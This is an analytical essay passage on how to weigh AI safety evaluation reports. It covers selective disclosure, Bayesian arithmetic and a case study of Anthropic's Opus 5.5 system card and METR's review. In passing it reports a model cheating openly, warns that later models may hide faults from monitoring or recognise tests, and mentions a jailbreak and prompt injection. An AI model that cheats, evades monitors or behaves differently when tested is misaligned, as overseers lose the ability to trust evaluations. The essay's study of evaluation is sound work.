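Suppose everyone knows that a developer has arranged exactly one test, and the developer can suppress a bad result. The public sees a clean report only if the test came out clean. Among the 1,000 models, there would still be 760 clean reports, 40 of them for models that have the problem. The chance that a model with a clean report has the problem therefore remains about 5%. When readers know there was only one test, the developer's ability to suppress a bad result doesn't make a clean report less reliable.

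With five independent tests, the developer can publish the best result and say nothing about the others. If the model has the problem, each test has a 20% chance of missing it, and the chance that at least one of the five comes out clean is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If the model doesn't have the problem, at least one of the five tests is almost certain to come back clean. The likelihood ratio of the published report is therefore about 0.67, instead of 0.22 for a single test, and the report lowers the chance of a problem only to about 14%. The report could be word for word the same in both cases. If the other four tests were all alarming and the developer had to publish them, the chance of a problem would be above 99%.

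The public may also see no report. If a developer always publishes clean results, silence after a known test means the result was bad, and a reader should raise the chance to 67%, as after an alarm.

The economist Paul Milgrom worked out the general logic in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). He considers a seller who knows how good a product is and can withhold information about it but can't lie. Sensible buyers assume that any withheld information is unfavourable, so the seller has little to gain by withholding it.

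Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each developer has the average score, 50, so the two with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the developer with 50 publishes. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too. Only the developer with 10 has no reason to publish, and readers can work out its score from the fact that it didn't.

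The argument holds only if readers know a result exists, the developer can prove it, and publishing it has no drawbacks. In AI testing, the first and last conditions often fail. Nondisclosure agreements can keep a test secret, and a full report may reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so even a developer with an excellent result might stay silent.

To allow for such innocent reasons, suppose a developer withholds every bad result and also half of the clean ones. The chance of silence is then 90% if the problem exists and 55% if it doesn't, so silence raises the chance of a problem from 20% to only 29%. A developer that announced each outside test when it began would find it much harder to hide a bad result, because readers would know about the test.

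### Questions to ask, in order

Few readers will ever calculate a likelihood ratio for a report on an AI model. They can get most of the benefit by asking six questions:

1. Scope: which claim did the evaluator test?
2. Access: which version of the model, and which records and staff, could it examine, and for how long?
3. Redaction: who could change or remove text, and would readers find out?
4. Method: if the problem existed, would this test probably have found it?
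5. Replication: has anyone else repeated the test, or could they?
6. Pay: who supplied the money, free model use or prospect of more work, and which mistake would they prefer?

The first thing to check is the report's scope, because a test can't support a claim it didn't address. The test's result is equally likely whether that claim is true or false, however honest and well paid the evaluator is. METR mainly tested GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment, so its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research is weak evidence that the model would follow instructions.

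OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows why it matters which version of a model an evaluator tested. Britain's AI Security Institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak" for the model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. A reader therefore has good evidence from the institute that an earlier version was vulnerable, but the only evidence that the released version was fixed comes from OpenAI and its external testers.

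Redactions do less harm if the evaluator has seen what they hide. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could compare what it knew with what the public would learn. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR also tried to mark where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence. Readers can then put less weight on those conclusions without discarding the rest.

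The question about method covers both the choices of tasks and settings that can move a score and whether the model could hide the problem. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught that, it would probably catch more worrying behaviour too. But METR warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. In the arithmetic, better concealment lowers *s*. If it cut *s* from 0.8 to 0.4 and left *f* at 0.1, a clean report would lower the chance of a problem to 14% instead of 5%.

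Readers don't have to trust an evaluator as much if others can replicate its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. A sceptic can try similar tasks on the same models, but not on the unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

The question of who paid comes last because the answers to the earlier questions can make it unimportant. If three other laboratories have reproduced a score, it hardly matters who paid for the first test.

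### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a long self-report, the *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). METR had tested the model before release and published a summary of that work the same day (METR, 2026), using the text that appears in the system card. The table applies the six questions to both documents.

| Question | Anthropic's self-report | METR's third-party evaluation |
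|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapons, hacking, AI research, alignment, safeguards and more | Effects on AI research at Anthropic |
| Access | Anthropic's own models, records and staff | For capability tests, use of the model through its programming interface over 10 business days |
| Redaction | Anthropic decided what to publish | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
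| Method | Internal tests and measures of research speed | Five tasks for capability tests, along with other evidence |
| Replication | Outsiders can test the public model but not check the internal measures | Outsiders can try similar tasks on the public model |
| Pay | Anthropic employs the testers and sells the model | Unpaid, but METR needs Anthropic for access |

Anthropic's and METR's assessments differ most in scope. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 can help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, and it judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. METR's work was about AI research and did not cover weapons or the model's alignment, so its involvement gives readers no further reason to trust Anthropic on either conclusion.

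In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says that external evaluators, including METR and a group called Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The next sentence is about the model's record score on Anthropic's own alignment test. METR had not confirmed that score, though a customer could reasonably assume from the order of the sentences that the outside evaluators had. By METR's reasoning about GPT-5.6 Sol, a better score is also less reassuring if the model has become better at recognising a test.

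METR looked at whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. One of its tasks was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition in training a small language model quickly. Another measured reasoning about conceptual arguments. These tasks can show what a model might contribute to research, but because they test the finished model, they can't directly measure how fast the company was working in the months before.

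In the system card, Anthropic says its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", and that external testing produced findings consistent with its conclusion. Findings can be consistent with a conclusion but about as likely if it is false, and such findings are very weak evidence for it. METR also says it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

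Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts with a 20% chance that AI had already doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. If the reader treats Anthropic as the lenient evaluator in the table above, the system card lowers this to 13%. If METR's evaluation had an *s* of only 0.5, because of its limited time and access, and an *f* of 0.1, a reassuring result would lower the chance further, to about 8%. But that holds only if METR's result was independent of Anthropic's. If METR relied heavily on what Anthropic told it, the chance should stay closer to 13%.

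METR was already working on a much deeper assessment at the time. It examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and in November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Although this is close to two, it doesn't contradict the system card, because METR measured the total acceleration and Anthropic's statement was about the part due to AI.

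Infobae reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The ends of METR's confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, would give 1.4 and 2.4. Anthropic's statement in September may therefore have been correct, but a reader who remembered only "less than two" would have had the wrong impression of the overall pace. Zvi reports that the estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card was at least 1.5 times, so the true figure could be below or above two.

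METR accepted the final wording about its own work, so Anthropic could not easily have misrepresented that work. The system card alone would not give readers this assurance. But readers can't tell from METR's approval what Anthropic's edits removed, so they need to allow for possible omissions in the summary.

The system card includes some results that are unfavourable to Anthropic. In tests without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. These results deserve more weight than equally precise favourable ones, because Anthropic had an interest in not reporting them. They also make it less likely that Anthropic withheld other unfavourable results.

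A developer can still choose which results to report. For prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every test "we report". This is stronger evidence if Anthropic reported every test it ran than if it reported five out of ten. The wording doesn't suggest that Anthropic hid anything, but readers would need a full list of the tests to know whether it left any out.

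### When two reports count as one

Agreement between Anthropic and METR may be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent evaluators. If two even-handed evaluators make unrelated mistakes, clean reports from both would lower the chance of a problem from 20% to about 1%. If the second evaluator merely repeated the first one's conclusion, the chance would stay at 5%, where the first report left it. If the second repeated that conclusion half the time and ran its own test the other half, the chance would be about 3%.

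Evaluators who share data can repeat each other's mistakes without copying each other's conclusions. In October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's claims about misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They say that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed no conclusions, so readers can be fairly confident that the review gives METR's real opinion. But if Anthropic's report left out an important incident, METR would probably have missed it too.

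Anthropic and METR have both estimated how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card, and METR later arrived at 1.9. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Both estimates draw on Anthropic's benchmark results, so their closeness doesn't rule out a flaw in those results. METR's work is more useful as a check on Anthropic's analysis and for the newer data it added.

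According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says the company plans to publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing. If it agrees with METR's analysis, readers will have two interpretations of largely the same evidence. Disagreement might be more informative, because it would show which conclusions depend on the analyst.

Two evaluators' findings are usually less closely linked when they share a donor than when they share data. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a donor makes the evaluators it funds lenient, and that they are otherwise even-handed. One clean report then lowers the chance of a problem from 20% to about 10%. A second lowers it to 4.3% if the evaluators have different donors, and to 5.3% if they have the same one. The difference is small because each evaluator still runs its own test and could find a problem the other missed.

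The gap grows if the donor has more influence. If an influenced evaluator gave every model a clean report, whatever it found, two clean reports would lower the chance to 9% with different donors and only 13% with the same donor. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, gives money to METR, so agreement between the two is probably a little less convincing than agreement between evaluators with no such tie. They still count as two evaluators, though, because the institute has its own staff and runs its own tests.

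Agreement between evaluators can be more convincing when they lean in opposite directions. If two lenient evaluators independently give a model a clean report, the chance of a problem falls from 20% to about 9%, but it falls to about 1% if one of the two is alarmist instead. Such pairs are hard to find for unreleased models, because a developer has little reason to give early access to an evaluator it expects to be harsh.
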